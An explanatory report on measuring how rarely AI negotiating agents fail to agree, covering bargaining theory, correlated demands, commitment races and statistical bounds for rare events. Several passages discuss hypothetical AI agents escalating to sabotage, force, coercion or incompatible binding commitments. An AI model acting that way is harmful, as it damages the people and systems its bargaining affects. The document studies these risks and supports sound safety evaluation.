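# Estimating how rarely AI agents fail to reach agreement: sample sizes, rare-event methods and the limits of verification

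## What a bargaining breakdown is and what is being estimated

A bargaining breakdown is an encounter in which the parties fail to agree, or fall into conflict, even though an available outcome would have been better for all of them. People have long studied such failures in wage talks, lawsuits and wars. They now also matter for AI agents, which are programs that run on language models and pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. For example, Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. If most of these encounters end well, the open questions are how often they break down and how to measure a rate that may be very small.

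A buyer will pay up to 100 for a used machine and the seller will accept 80 or more, but they negotiate and fail to agree. The two limits are their reservation prices, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest a seller will accept. The range between them is the bargaining zone, or zone of possible agreement. At a price of 90 each side gains 10, and at 82 the buyer gains 18 and the seller 2. The total is 20 at any price in the zone. This total is the gains from agreement, which the buyer and seller lost when they failed to make a deal.

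The limits depend on each party's outside option, which is whatever that party gets if the talks fail. For example, the seller might have another bidder at 80, and the buyer might know a dealer who charges 100. In a shop, the outside option is to walk away, but in other settings it can be much worse. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni lets it range from leaving a contested resource alone to starting a conflict over it. DiGiovanni also uses "bargaining" in the economist Thomas Schelling's wide sense, to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, which includes algorithmic trading, litigation and diplomacy as well as haggling.

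Agreement is hard because the zone holds many prices and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as one with several stable outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else, where the parties disagree about which to choose. Buyer and seller both prefer a sale at either 82 or 98 to no sale, but they can still fail to trade if the buyer insists on 82 and the seller on 98. Bargaining theory explains why even capable agents may fail in this way.

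### When no deal is the right result

If the buyer will instead pay at most 80 and the seller wants at least 100, no price suits both, and they should stop. This is a correct no-deal, an encounter that ends without agreement because no agreement would have benefited every party.

Both conversations end in "no sale", and an observer who doesn't know the limits can't tell them apart. Most figures from the field have this problem. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on failed negotiations, reports the reviewers' own survey, in which people said that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. It also cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended without agreement. Neither figure is a breakdown rate, because ending without a deal was the correct outcome in an unknown share of those negotiations.

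Experimenters can do better, because they set the limits themselves. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate across organisations, counts an impasse as the correct conclusion where no feasible agreement exists and as a search failure where one does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction on a larger scale in *TERMS-Bench*. They had each of 13 language models bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart 1,800 times, and left no bargaining zone in 600 of those encounters. A flawless negotiator would therefore walk away from those 600, and none of them would count as a breakdown. In the other 1,200, Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement 99.3% of the time, which leaves about eight breakdowns.

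An agent can also fail by accepting a bad deal, which is a different kind of failure from a breakdown. For example, an agent that buys at 105 when its limit is 100 harms its owner, but the purchase still raises the deal rate. Only one of the 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* made a deal when no deal could satisfy both sides' limits, and it did so once in 600 tries. But the weaker models in Liang and Xu's negotiations quite often accepted contracts that lost money for one side.

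Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that a party may prefer no deal even when the prices overlap. They asked people about their last negotiation that ended without agreement, and respondents described 44% of the failures as wanted by neither side, 39% as forced by one side and 17% as wanted by both. A seller might, for example, refuse 85 today in order to look tough to the next ten buyers. This is a breakdown if only today's sale counts, but it may make sense for the seller's business as a whole. Whoever measures breakdowns therefore has to decide which payoffs count, and should do so before seeing the results.

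### Impasse, delay and force

The failed sale of the machine is an impasse, the mildest degree of breakdown: the parties part, and each keeps its outside option.

Delay is harder to notice because the encounter still ends in a deal, so a count of impasses misses the loss. If the 20 to be gained shrinks by a tenth after each round of talks, parties who settle in the fourth round share 14.6. The agents in Liang and Xu's study reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but delay used up between 21% and 34% of the value they could have created, under the study's assumptions about losses from waiting.

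The third degree is sabotage or force. A party may wreck the thing in dispute, attack the other side's systems, or carry out a threat. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell that shows why even a war with a winner is a breakdown. Two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each state's payoff by 25. On average, fighting leaves them with 35 and 15. If they agreed on the odds and drew lots for the territory with those odds, they would average 60 and 40, so both do worse by fighting.

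When the parties can use force, they can also lose more than the gains from agreement. The buyer and seller could lose at most the 20 they might have gained, because each could fall back on its outside option. In a fight, each side can destroy the other's outside option.

Researchers who write about bargaining between advanced AI systems worry mostly about this third degree. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes bargaining failure as leaving each actor much worse off than it could have been under a negotiated agreement, and holds that the worst cases could include human extinction. Torges draws an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to one. Similarly, AI systems that faithfully serve their developers could fight each other. Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining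 may grow massively with the capabilities of the actors. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats good bargaining as a skill distinct from success at learning in general, so intelligence does not guarantee that AI systems will avoid these failures.

These arguments from theory and human history establish how bad a breakdown could be, but not how likely one is. AI could also help prevent conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list military escalation, coercion and extortion among the dangers, but they note that AI systems might also mediate disputes or monitor agreements. Their definition of conflict is very broad. It covers any outcome, in a setting where interests partly clash, that the parties could have replaced with one better for some and worse for none, so it includes both wars and overfished lakes. The rate of violence therefore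 can't be inferred from a rate of "conflict" in this sense, nor can it be inferred from an impasse rate in price negotiations.

### What the probability refers to

A breakdown probability needs a few more terms. A scenario is a fixed description of the situation: the stakes, outside options, information, deadline and instructions. An episode is one complete run of a scenario with particular agents. A scenario distribution gives the frequencies with which scenarios, and pairings of agents, come up. The breakdown probability is then the chance that an episode drawn from a stated distribution ends in breakdown. If scenario $s$ comes up with frequency $w_s$, and an episode of it breaks down with probability $q_s$, the overall probability is

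$$p = \sum_s w_s\, q_s .$$

The overall breakdown rate changes when the mix of scenarios changes, even if every agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose 99% of scenarios are routine, with one breakdown in 10,000 episodes, and 1% are tense, with one in 20. The overall rate is about 6 in 10,000. If the tense scenarios grow to 10% of the mix, the rate rises to about 51 in 10,000.

Small details of a scenario can matter as much. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a study in which 29% of negotiations between American and Taiwanese participants ended in impasse. For a second study, the experimenters told participants that their goal was to reach an agreement and gave the minimum score it had to yield. Impasses fell to 1 in 87. Many laboratory tasks also have very wide bargaining zones, which make agreement easy. The review gives widths of 72% to 100% for one popular exercise, compared with around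 5% for car purchases. A low impasse rate in scenarios with wide bargaining zones is therefore little evidence of a low rate in scenarios with narrow ones.

The breakdown rate also depends on the agents. On the same 1,200 feasible encounters in *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini failed to agree 47.8% of the time and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 0.1% of the time. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where AI agents traded books for employees, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, although those outcomes were not breakdown rates. The rate describes a pair of agents, because whether they agree depends on both. Torges expects a system to do well against counterparts like the ones it met in training, and worse against an independently developed system. Tests of a model against copies of itself would miss that difference.

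Finally, the probability depends on how a breakdown is defined. It could mean that the parties reached no agreement although a zone of possible agreement existed, that they agreed only after more than a tenth of the value had been lost, or that one side used force. A statement such as "these agents break down once in a thousand encounters" is incomplete without this definition and the details above.

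Even a complete statement of the rate does not show where the breakdowns come from. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agents in the same scenario can reach a deal in one run and an impasse in the next. Scenarios also differ in how likely they are to produce a breakdown. An overall rate of one in a thousand could mean that every scenario breaks down once in a thousand episodes, or that one scenario in a thousand breaks down every time and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who kept rerunning one ordinary scenario would never see a breakdown. The remedies differ too, since a developer could find and remove the specific trigger in the second case.

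Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, draw this distinction for single questions put to a language model. They define the probability that one fixed question produces an unwanted answer, then examine how that probability varies across questions. Many questions had a small probability above zero, and the few with the largest probabilities often accounted for much of the risk. The distinction applies directly to bargaining episodes, but the same pattern may not hold because episodes are longer and involve at least two agents. Most experiments can't separate the two quantities. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, switched off random word choice in the models under test and ran each episode once, which allows a clean comparison of models but can't show how often a repeat of the same scenario would have ended differently.

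### Why small rates matter

Suppose bargaining between agents breaks down once in a million episodes, and the agents conduct ten million episodes a day. On average, there would be ten breakdowns a day, or 3,650 a year, but a test of 1,000 episodes would produce only 0.001. Jones and colleagues describe the same mismatch for language models in general, where evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions daily.

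If $N$ episodes are independent and each has probability $p$ of breaking down, the chance of at least one breakdown is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at one in a million, that chance is 63% over a million episodes and more than 99.99% over ten million. The formula does not apply if breakdowns cluster, although the average of ten a day still holds. If many agents share a flaw that only an unusual market condition sets off, the year's 3,650 breakdowns could all happen on the same day.

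Whether ten breakdowns a day are tolerable depends on their severity. Losing ten sales of used machines matters little, but ten acts of sabotage against power grids would be an emergency.

There are three common ways to turn such judgments into a criterion of success. A hard constraint is a requirement that a system must meet whatever its other merits, such as "conflict must never occur". A weighted objective is a score that breakdowns lower, but other gains can offset the loss. A tail-risk threshold is a numerical limit on the probability or average severity of the worst outcomes, such as "fewer than one conflict per million episodes".

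The three can rank the same systems differently, regardless of whether anyone can verify that a system meets them. In *TERMS-Bench*, GLM-5.1 agreed in 95.1% of the feasible encounters and captured on average 69% of the available gains for its own side, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% and captured 52%. GLM-5.1 ranks first under a weighted objective that counts only average gains. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro meets a limit of one breakdown per hundred feasible encounters and GLM-5.1 does not, while both fail a rule against any breakdown.

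## What bargaining theory says about when agreement fails

A rule against any breakdown makes sense only if agents could in principle always reach the deals available to them. Economists and political scientists have asked for decades why parties who reason well would pass up a deal that benefits both. They have found several reasons and have proved that, in one simple setting, some worthwhile deals must fail.

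### Why rational parties fight

As with the disputed territory described earlier, there is usually a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, works out the range of such settlements for two players who have $100 to divide. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. More generally, suppose player A would win with probability $p$, and war costs the players $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the stake. If neither player likes gambling for its own sake and the stake is divisible, both prefer war to be avoided whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

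$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B .$$

The width of this bargaining zone is the sum of the two costs, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon's first explanation for why war still happens is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. But they can't both be right, and they could agree on the odds by sharing what they know. Private information therefore explains the war only if the players also have a reason to hide it or lie about it.

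Fearon models this with a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. For example, suppose A and B are dividing $100 and each is equally likely to win a war over it. War would cost A $20, while B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40 and only B knows it. If A demands $50, B always accepts. If A demands $60, B fights whenever its cost is below $10, which gives a 25% chance of war. A knowingly takes that risk because demanding $60 earns it $52.50 on average, more than any other demand would.

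B can't fix this by announcing its cost, because it would claim a low cost whether or not that was true, in order to face a smaller demand. Fearon proves that such announcements leave the risk of war unchanged if A does not pick its demand at random. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected bluster and largely ignored the warning. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more believable, but they work partly because they raise the risk of war. In 1904 Japan's army was stronger than Russia believed, but Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

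The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins the $100 with probability 75%. Each player can get $55 on average by striking first, and no division of $100 gives both of them $55. Both would prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thinks they more often shrink the zone than eliminate it.

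Shifts in power seem to matter more. A declining state may attack now because its rising rival can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Concessions can cause the same problem if they strengthen whoever receives them. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, partly because it didn't trust Stalin to stop there.

Finally, agreement can fail because the stakes are hard to divide, as with the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. Drawing lots still requires the loser to accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

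These explanations cover when war is possible, but not how often it will happen. Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of anyone to enforce agreements are constant features of international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that whether war follows is partly a matter of chance. If so, a probability is the right thing to estimate, but theory alone doesn't give its value.

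### A proof that some good deals must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller, one buyer and a single indivisible object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's value. They prove that no bargaining procedure can make the trade happen every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, under these assumptions:

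- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its range, with positive probability density throughout.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Both parties are neutral towards risk, and the value of the object to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Both take part voluntarily, so each must expect at least as much from bargaining as from staying away.
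- No outsider subsidises the trade.
- The parties play an equilibrium, which means that each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including those that allow any number of offers and messages. This is because a mediator could ask the parties for their true values and then do whatever they would have done in equilibrium under those rules. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which the parties have no reason to lie.

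A buyer who values the object at 0.9 could pretend to value it at 0.6 and hope to pay less, so the procedure has to leave that buyer enough profit to make honesty more attractive. The seller needs a similar incentive. When both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the trades generate enough value to cover these profits only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by an average of at least 1/2 across the trades that take place. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gap would be only 1/3, which is too small to cover them.

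The remedy is to give up the trades with the smallest gaps. If the parties trade only when the gap is at least $d$, the average gap among their trades is $(1+2d)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $d = 1/4$. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this is the best that any procedure can do. The chance of a trade is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{9}{32},$$

compared with 1/2 if every worthwhile trade took place. The difference is 7/32, so 7/16 of worthwhile trades, or about 44%, end in breakdown.

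A simple game achieves this optimum. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value $v_1$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}v_1+\tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v_2$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v_2+\tfrac{1}{12}$. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, any price in between would benefit both. But each shades its price in the hope of a better deal, so the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they don't trade.

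The lost deals are the least valuable ones. In the uniform example, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but this loses only about 16% of the possible gains. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distributions of the two independent values, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Their result gives no similar guarantee for the number of deals that succeed.

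So in some settings even perfectly capable agents cannot avoid breakdown entirely. They can if an assumption fails. For example, if the seller's value always lies below 0.4 and the buyer's above 0.6, they can agree in advance to trade at 0.5. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Tests that use only a few fixed values may therefore leave out the cases that make agreement difficult.

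An outsider could also pay for full efficiency, but in the uniform example the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead let the object's value to a party depend on that party's wealth, and show that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to private information.

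Equilibrium is the most doubtful assumption for language models. Agents that honestly reveal their limits, or that settle for less than they could get, can agree more often than the theorem allows for self-interested parties. The 99.3% agreement rate in *TERMS-Bench* therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. But agents can also lose gains through mistakes.

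### When both sides demand too much

Bargaining often breaks down only when both agents make high demands. Suppose two agents each claim either 40 or 60 out of 100, without seeing the other's claim, and each claims 60 in 1% of episodes. They get what they claimed if the total is at most 100 and nothing otherwise, so bargaining breaks down only if both claim 60.

If the two choices are independent, both agents claim 60 in $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000, episodes. If the choices are perfectly correlated, both claim 60 whenever either does, and the rate is 1 in 100. If one agent always claims 40 when the other claims 60, they never break down. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the choices, the rate is

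$$0.01^2 + \rho \times 0.01 \times 0.99 ,$$

so a correlation of only 0.1 makes breakdown about eleven times as common as under independence.

A developer could test each agent alone a million times and confirm almost exactly that it makes a high claim 1% of the time, but the rate at which both make high claims at once could still be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. Measuring that joint rate requires testing the agents together.

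The agents' claims can coincide even without communication. Suppose 2% of scenarios are tense, and in these each agent claims 60 half the time, independently of the other. In all other scenarios both claim 40. Each agent still claims 60 in 1% of episodes overall, but 1 in 200 episodes now ends in breakdown. A developer could work out how often both claim 60 by testing each agent separately in every scenario and multiplying the two agents' rates within each scenario. This fails once the agents exchange messages, because each agent's claim then depends on what the other has written.

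Copies of one model share more than the scenario they face. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often three copies of a model made the same mistake about a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Differences in how hard the teammates were to read were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the copies erred independently. Claude Opus 5.5's joint errors were 1.66 times as common as this predicted, while two smaller models showed no such excess. Hanabi isn't bargaining, so the multipliers don't carry over, but they show that independence is a poor default assumption.

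Similarity can also help. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better with each other in tasks where they had to choose without communicating. If two copies of a model make the same claim, they reach agreement when that claim is 40 but fail when it is 60. The effect of pairing a model with itself therefore has to be measured, and it may make agreement more likely in some scenarios and less likely in others.

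### Agents that commit before they look

A demand for 60% of a resource is more dangerous if the agent can't withdraw it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to make this demand. If it takes time to verify what the other side has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

DiGiovanni's 2026 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk generalises this case. It has two phases and two agents, Alice and Bob. In the first phase, each can make binding commitments about how it will bargain, open or close channels that would reveal the other's commitments, or take time to prepare. Each eventually commits to a program, a complete procedure for bargaining. The second phase starts when each knows the other's program. The programs then produce demands and plans for what to do if the talks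 fail. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each follows its plan, which may mean conflict.

Each program can respond to the other. For example, Alice's could demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. The model also assumes that all commitments are credible and that there is no private information, so it sets aside both of Fearon's main explanations. Perhaps surprisingly, the two could still clash.

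DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains how agreement can fail when Alice and Bob each choose a program to make demands for them. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, and then make a compatible demand. But Alice can anticipate this and write her program to demand more if Bob looks, since looking suggests that he is ready to concede. Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but this gives Alice a reason to demand more from such programs. If Bob is willing to risk a clash, he may prefer to commit to a firm demand without looking, and Alice may reason the same way.

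DiGiovanni doubts that two very capable agents would reason similarly enough to predict each other, because even agents with the same theory of rational choice may model the problem differently or notice different evidence. Past behaviour is also a weak guide if the earlier encounters had much lower stakes.

DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume equilibrium play, because its agents have a reason to avoid learning what the other will do. In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does, and choosing that strategy normally requires a good idea of what the other will do. The alternative is to ask what each agent might plausibly believe about the other and which commitment would look best given those beliefs.

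Even assuming that the agents are in equilibrium does not determine the breakdown rate, because the demand game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent always claims 60 and the other always claims 40, and negotiations never break down. In the third, each agent claims 60 a third of the time, and negotiations break down in one episode out of nine. Agents that each claim 60 only 1% of the time are not in equilibrium, since either could gain by claiming 60 more often. A low rate measured today could therefore rise if further training made the agents better at pursuing their own gains.

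DiGiovanni shows that a clash is possible, but explicitly doesn't call it inevitable and doesn't estimate how often one would happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions initial tests of whether current models are willing to make unwise commitments. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

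### Features that make a scenario dangerous

Theory suggests which scenarios are more likely to end without agreement, so a tester can sample them more heavily. Private information is the best-supported predictor of failure, especially when the bargaining zone is narrow. In the uniform example, every failed trade has a bargaining zone narrower than 1/4. A test that shows each agent the other's limits removes this cause of failure and will probably make the agents look safer than they are.

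Agents that can't make binding commitments may fail to agree because the other side doesn't believe their promises. But the ability to commit can also prevent agreement, since agents may lock themselves into incompatible demands. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) finds that even the possibility that the seller is a type that always insists on the entire surplus can cause delay, provided that the seller's possible costs are far enough apart.

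A deadline removes the chance to correct a mistake. Two agents that both claim 60 can try again if there is time for another round, but not if the first claims are final. Deadlines also put pressure on parties to accept a poor offer, but *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) shows that a party that can't tailor its plan to each stage of the talks may rationally reject such an offer even in the last round. A language-model agent that loses track of the rounds might behave similarly.

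Weak outside options make each breakdown worse for the parties, but they don't always make it more likely. In the earlier $100 example, A's best demand led to a 25% chance of war. If war costs A $30 instead of $20, A demands only $55 and the chance falls to 12.5%. If A's cost stays at $20 but B's could be anything up to $80, A demands $80 and the chance rises to 37.5%. But if A knows that B's cost lies between $20 and $60, A demands $70 and B always accepts. B's outside option is equally poor on average in the last two cases, so the difference in the chance of war comes from how much A knows about it.

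## What a series of tests without a breakdown shows

Since theory doesn't give the breakdown probability, developers have to estimate it from tests. Suppose a developer draws 120 episodes from a stated scenario distribution and none ends in breakdown. The observed rate is zero, but a true rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 100, could easily have produced the same result.

### The zero-failure bound

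If each episode breaks down with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ episodes end well is $(1-p)^n$. A system that breaks down 10% of the time would get through 120 episodes cleanly only about three times in a million, so the developer can rule that rate out. A system that breaks down 1% of the time would do so 30% of the time, so the developer can't rule that out. By convention, statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is then the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

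$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 120 episodes the bound is 2.5%. Because $\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound for $n$ episodes is close to $3/n$. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

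| Episodes, all without a breakdown | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

A bound ten times lower requires ten times as many clean episodes. Greater confidence also requires more episodes. At 99% confidence the rule becomes $4.6/n$, so a bound of one in a million requires 4.6 million clean episodes.

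The 95% confidence level means that if the true breakdown rate is above the bound, a test of that size will show no breakdowns less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. The bound applies only to the distribution of scenarios that the developer sampled, and it is too low if the episodes are related to one another.

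Some designers of agent tests already use the rule to plan their experiments. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses it to calculate that a few hundred runs are needed for each combination of conditions to support a claim that damage occurs in fewer than 1% of runs.

Ruling out a high failure rate takes far fewer runs than measuring a low one. About 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate. But if the rate is 1 in 100,000, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of failures, which would be about 100 in that many runs.

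### When some episodes break down

The same reasoning works when the test produces $k$ breakdowns. The upper bound is the breakdown rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer breakdowns is 5%. For 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.30% with no breakdowns, 0.47% with one and 0.63% with two.

This bound is calculated in the same way as the upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more breakdowns would be equally unlikely. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is slightly higher than the one-sided bound. In *TERMS-Bench*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to agree in about eight of 1,200 feasible encounters, a rate of 0.67%. If those encounters are independent, the interval runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate above 1%.

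Many researchers use a simpler formula, which takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts a margin:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The formula treats the observed rate as if it varied around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. This normal approximation works well when a test produces many breakdowns and many successes. But when the expected number of breakdowns is close to zero, the distribution is lopsided, because the count can't fall below zero but can rise well above its average.

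The formula fails completely when no episode breaks down, because the margin is then zero. It gives the interval "0% to 0%" after ten clean episodes as well as after ten million. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, show that this happens in practice, on a test of language models with only 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.)

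The formula remains unreliable when a test has only a few breakdowns. With one breakdown in 1,000 episodes, it gives a range from −0.1% to 0.3%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval reaches almost 0.6%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the formula's "95%" interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because the interval from a test with exactly one failure just reaches 0.5% at 591 trials and just misses it at 592.

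Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call them wastefully conservative and, like Bowyer and colleagues, prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is narrower and comes close to the stated confidence level on average. But Brown and colleagues also show that when the true rate is very close to zero, a 95% Wilson interval can contain it only about 84% of the time. Developers who need a guarantee for rare breakdowns therefore have good reason to accept the wider Clopper-Pearson interval.

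### Detection probability and power

A test's detection probability is the chance that it produces at least one breakdown. For $n$ independent episodes, each with probability $p$ of a breakdown, this is $1-(1-p)^n$. If breakdowns occur once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 120 episodes has only an 11% chance of producing one. Of 100 developers who each ran such a test, about 89 would see no breakdowns. A 95% chance of detection would require 2,995 episodes per developer.

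A test that rarely approves unsafe systems can still reject many safe ones. A test's power is its chance of reaching the right verdict when a stated alternative is true. Suppose a developer will declare the breakdown rate to be below 1 in 1,000 only if 2,995 episodes are all clean. A system with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 5% of the time. A system that breaks down half as often should pass, but would do so only 22% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 the power is 74%, and it doesn't reach 95% until the true rate is nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

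Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats statistical power as one of the conditions for any safety claim. Kaur compares AI testing with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require trials with enough power to support the claims made about a drug. Kaur calculates that requiring 299 trials without a failure leaves less than a 5% chance of wrongly approving a system that fails 1% of the time.

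### What the tester believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics combines the test results with a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate was before the test. The result is a posterior, which describes how likely each rate is after the test.

Suppose a developer considers only two breakdown rates possible, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and thinks they are equally likely. The developer then runs 520 episodes without a breakdown, as many as there are prompts in the safety benchmark AdvBench. The chance of this result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to only 56%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 93%.

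Kaur uses such comparisons to show that a clean record is weak evidence when failures are rare but can be strong evidence when they are common. A single failure can even count in a system's favour. A developer would expect about five failures in 520 episodes at a rate of 1 in 100, so seeing only one is evidence for a lower rate. But when choosing between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure is evidence for the higher rate.

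A full analysis allows every rate between 0 and 1. A convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Its average is $a/(a+b)$, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe it as equivalent to having already seen $a$ failures in $a+b$ trials. After $k$ breakdowns in $n$ episodes, the developer only has to add the new counts:

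$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k).$$

Suppose two developers see the same 120 episodes without a breakdown. One starts with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every breakdown rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The other expects breakdowns to be rare and starts with Beta(1, 999), which averages 1 in 1,000. In the table, each developer gives a 95% probability that the rate is below the upper limit.

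| | Uniform prior | Prior that expects rare breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate before the test | 50% | 0.10% |
| 95% upper limit before the test | 95% | 0.30% |
| Average rate after 120 clean episodes | 0.82% | 0.09% |
| 95% upper limit after 120 clean episodes | 2.4% | 0.27% |
| 95% upper limit after 30,000 clean episodes | 0.0100% | 0.0097% |

After 120 episodes, the two developers' upper limits differ by a factor of nine. The second developer's limit was 0.30% before the test and has barely moved, so it comes almost entirely from the prior, which has the same effect as adding 999 imaginary episodes without a breakdown. After 30,000 real episodes, those 999 hardly matter and the two developers almost agree. But 30,000 episodes are too few to resolve a disagreement about rates near one in a million, so at that level the result again depends mostly on the prior.

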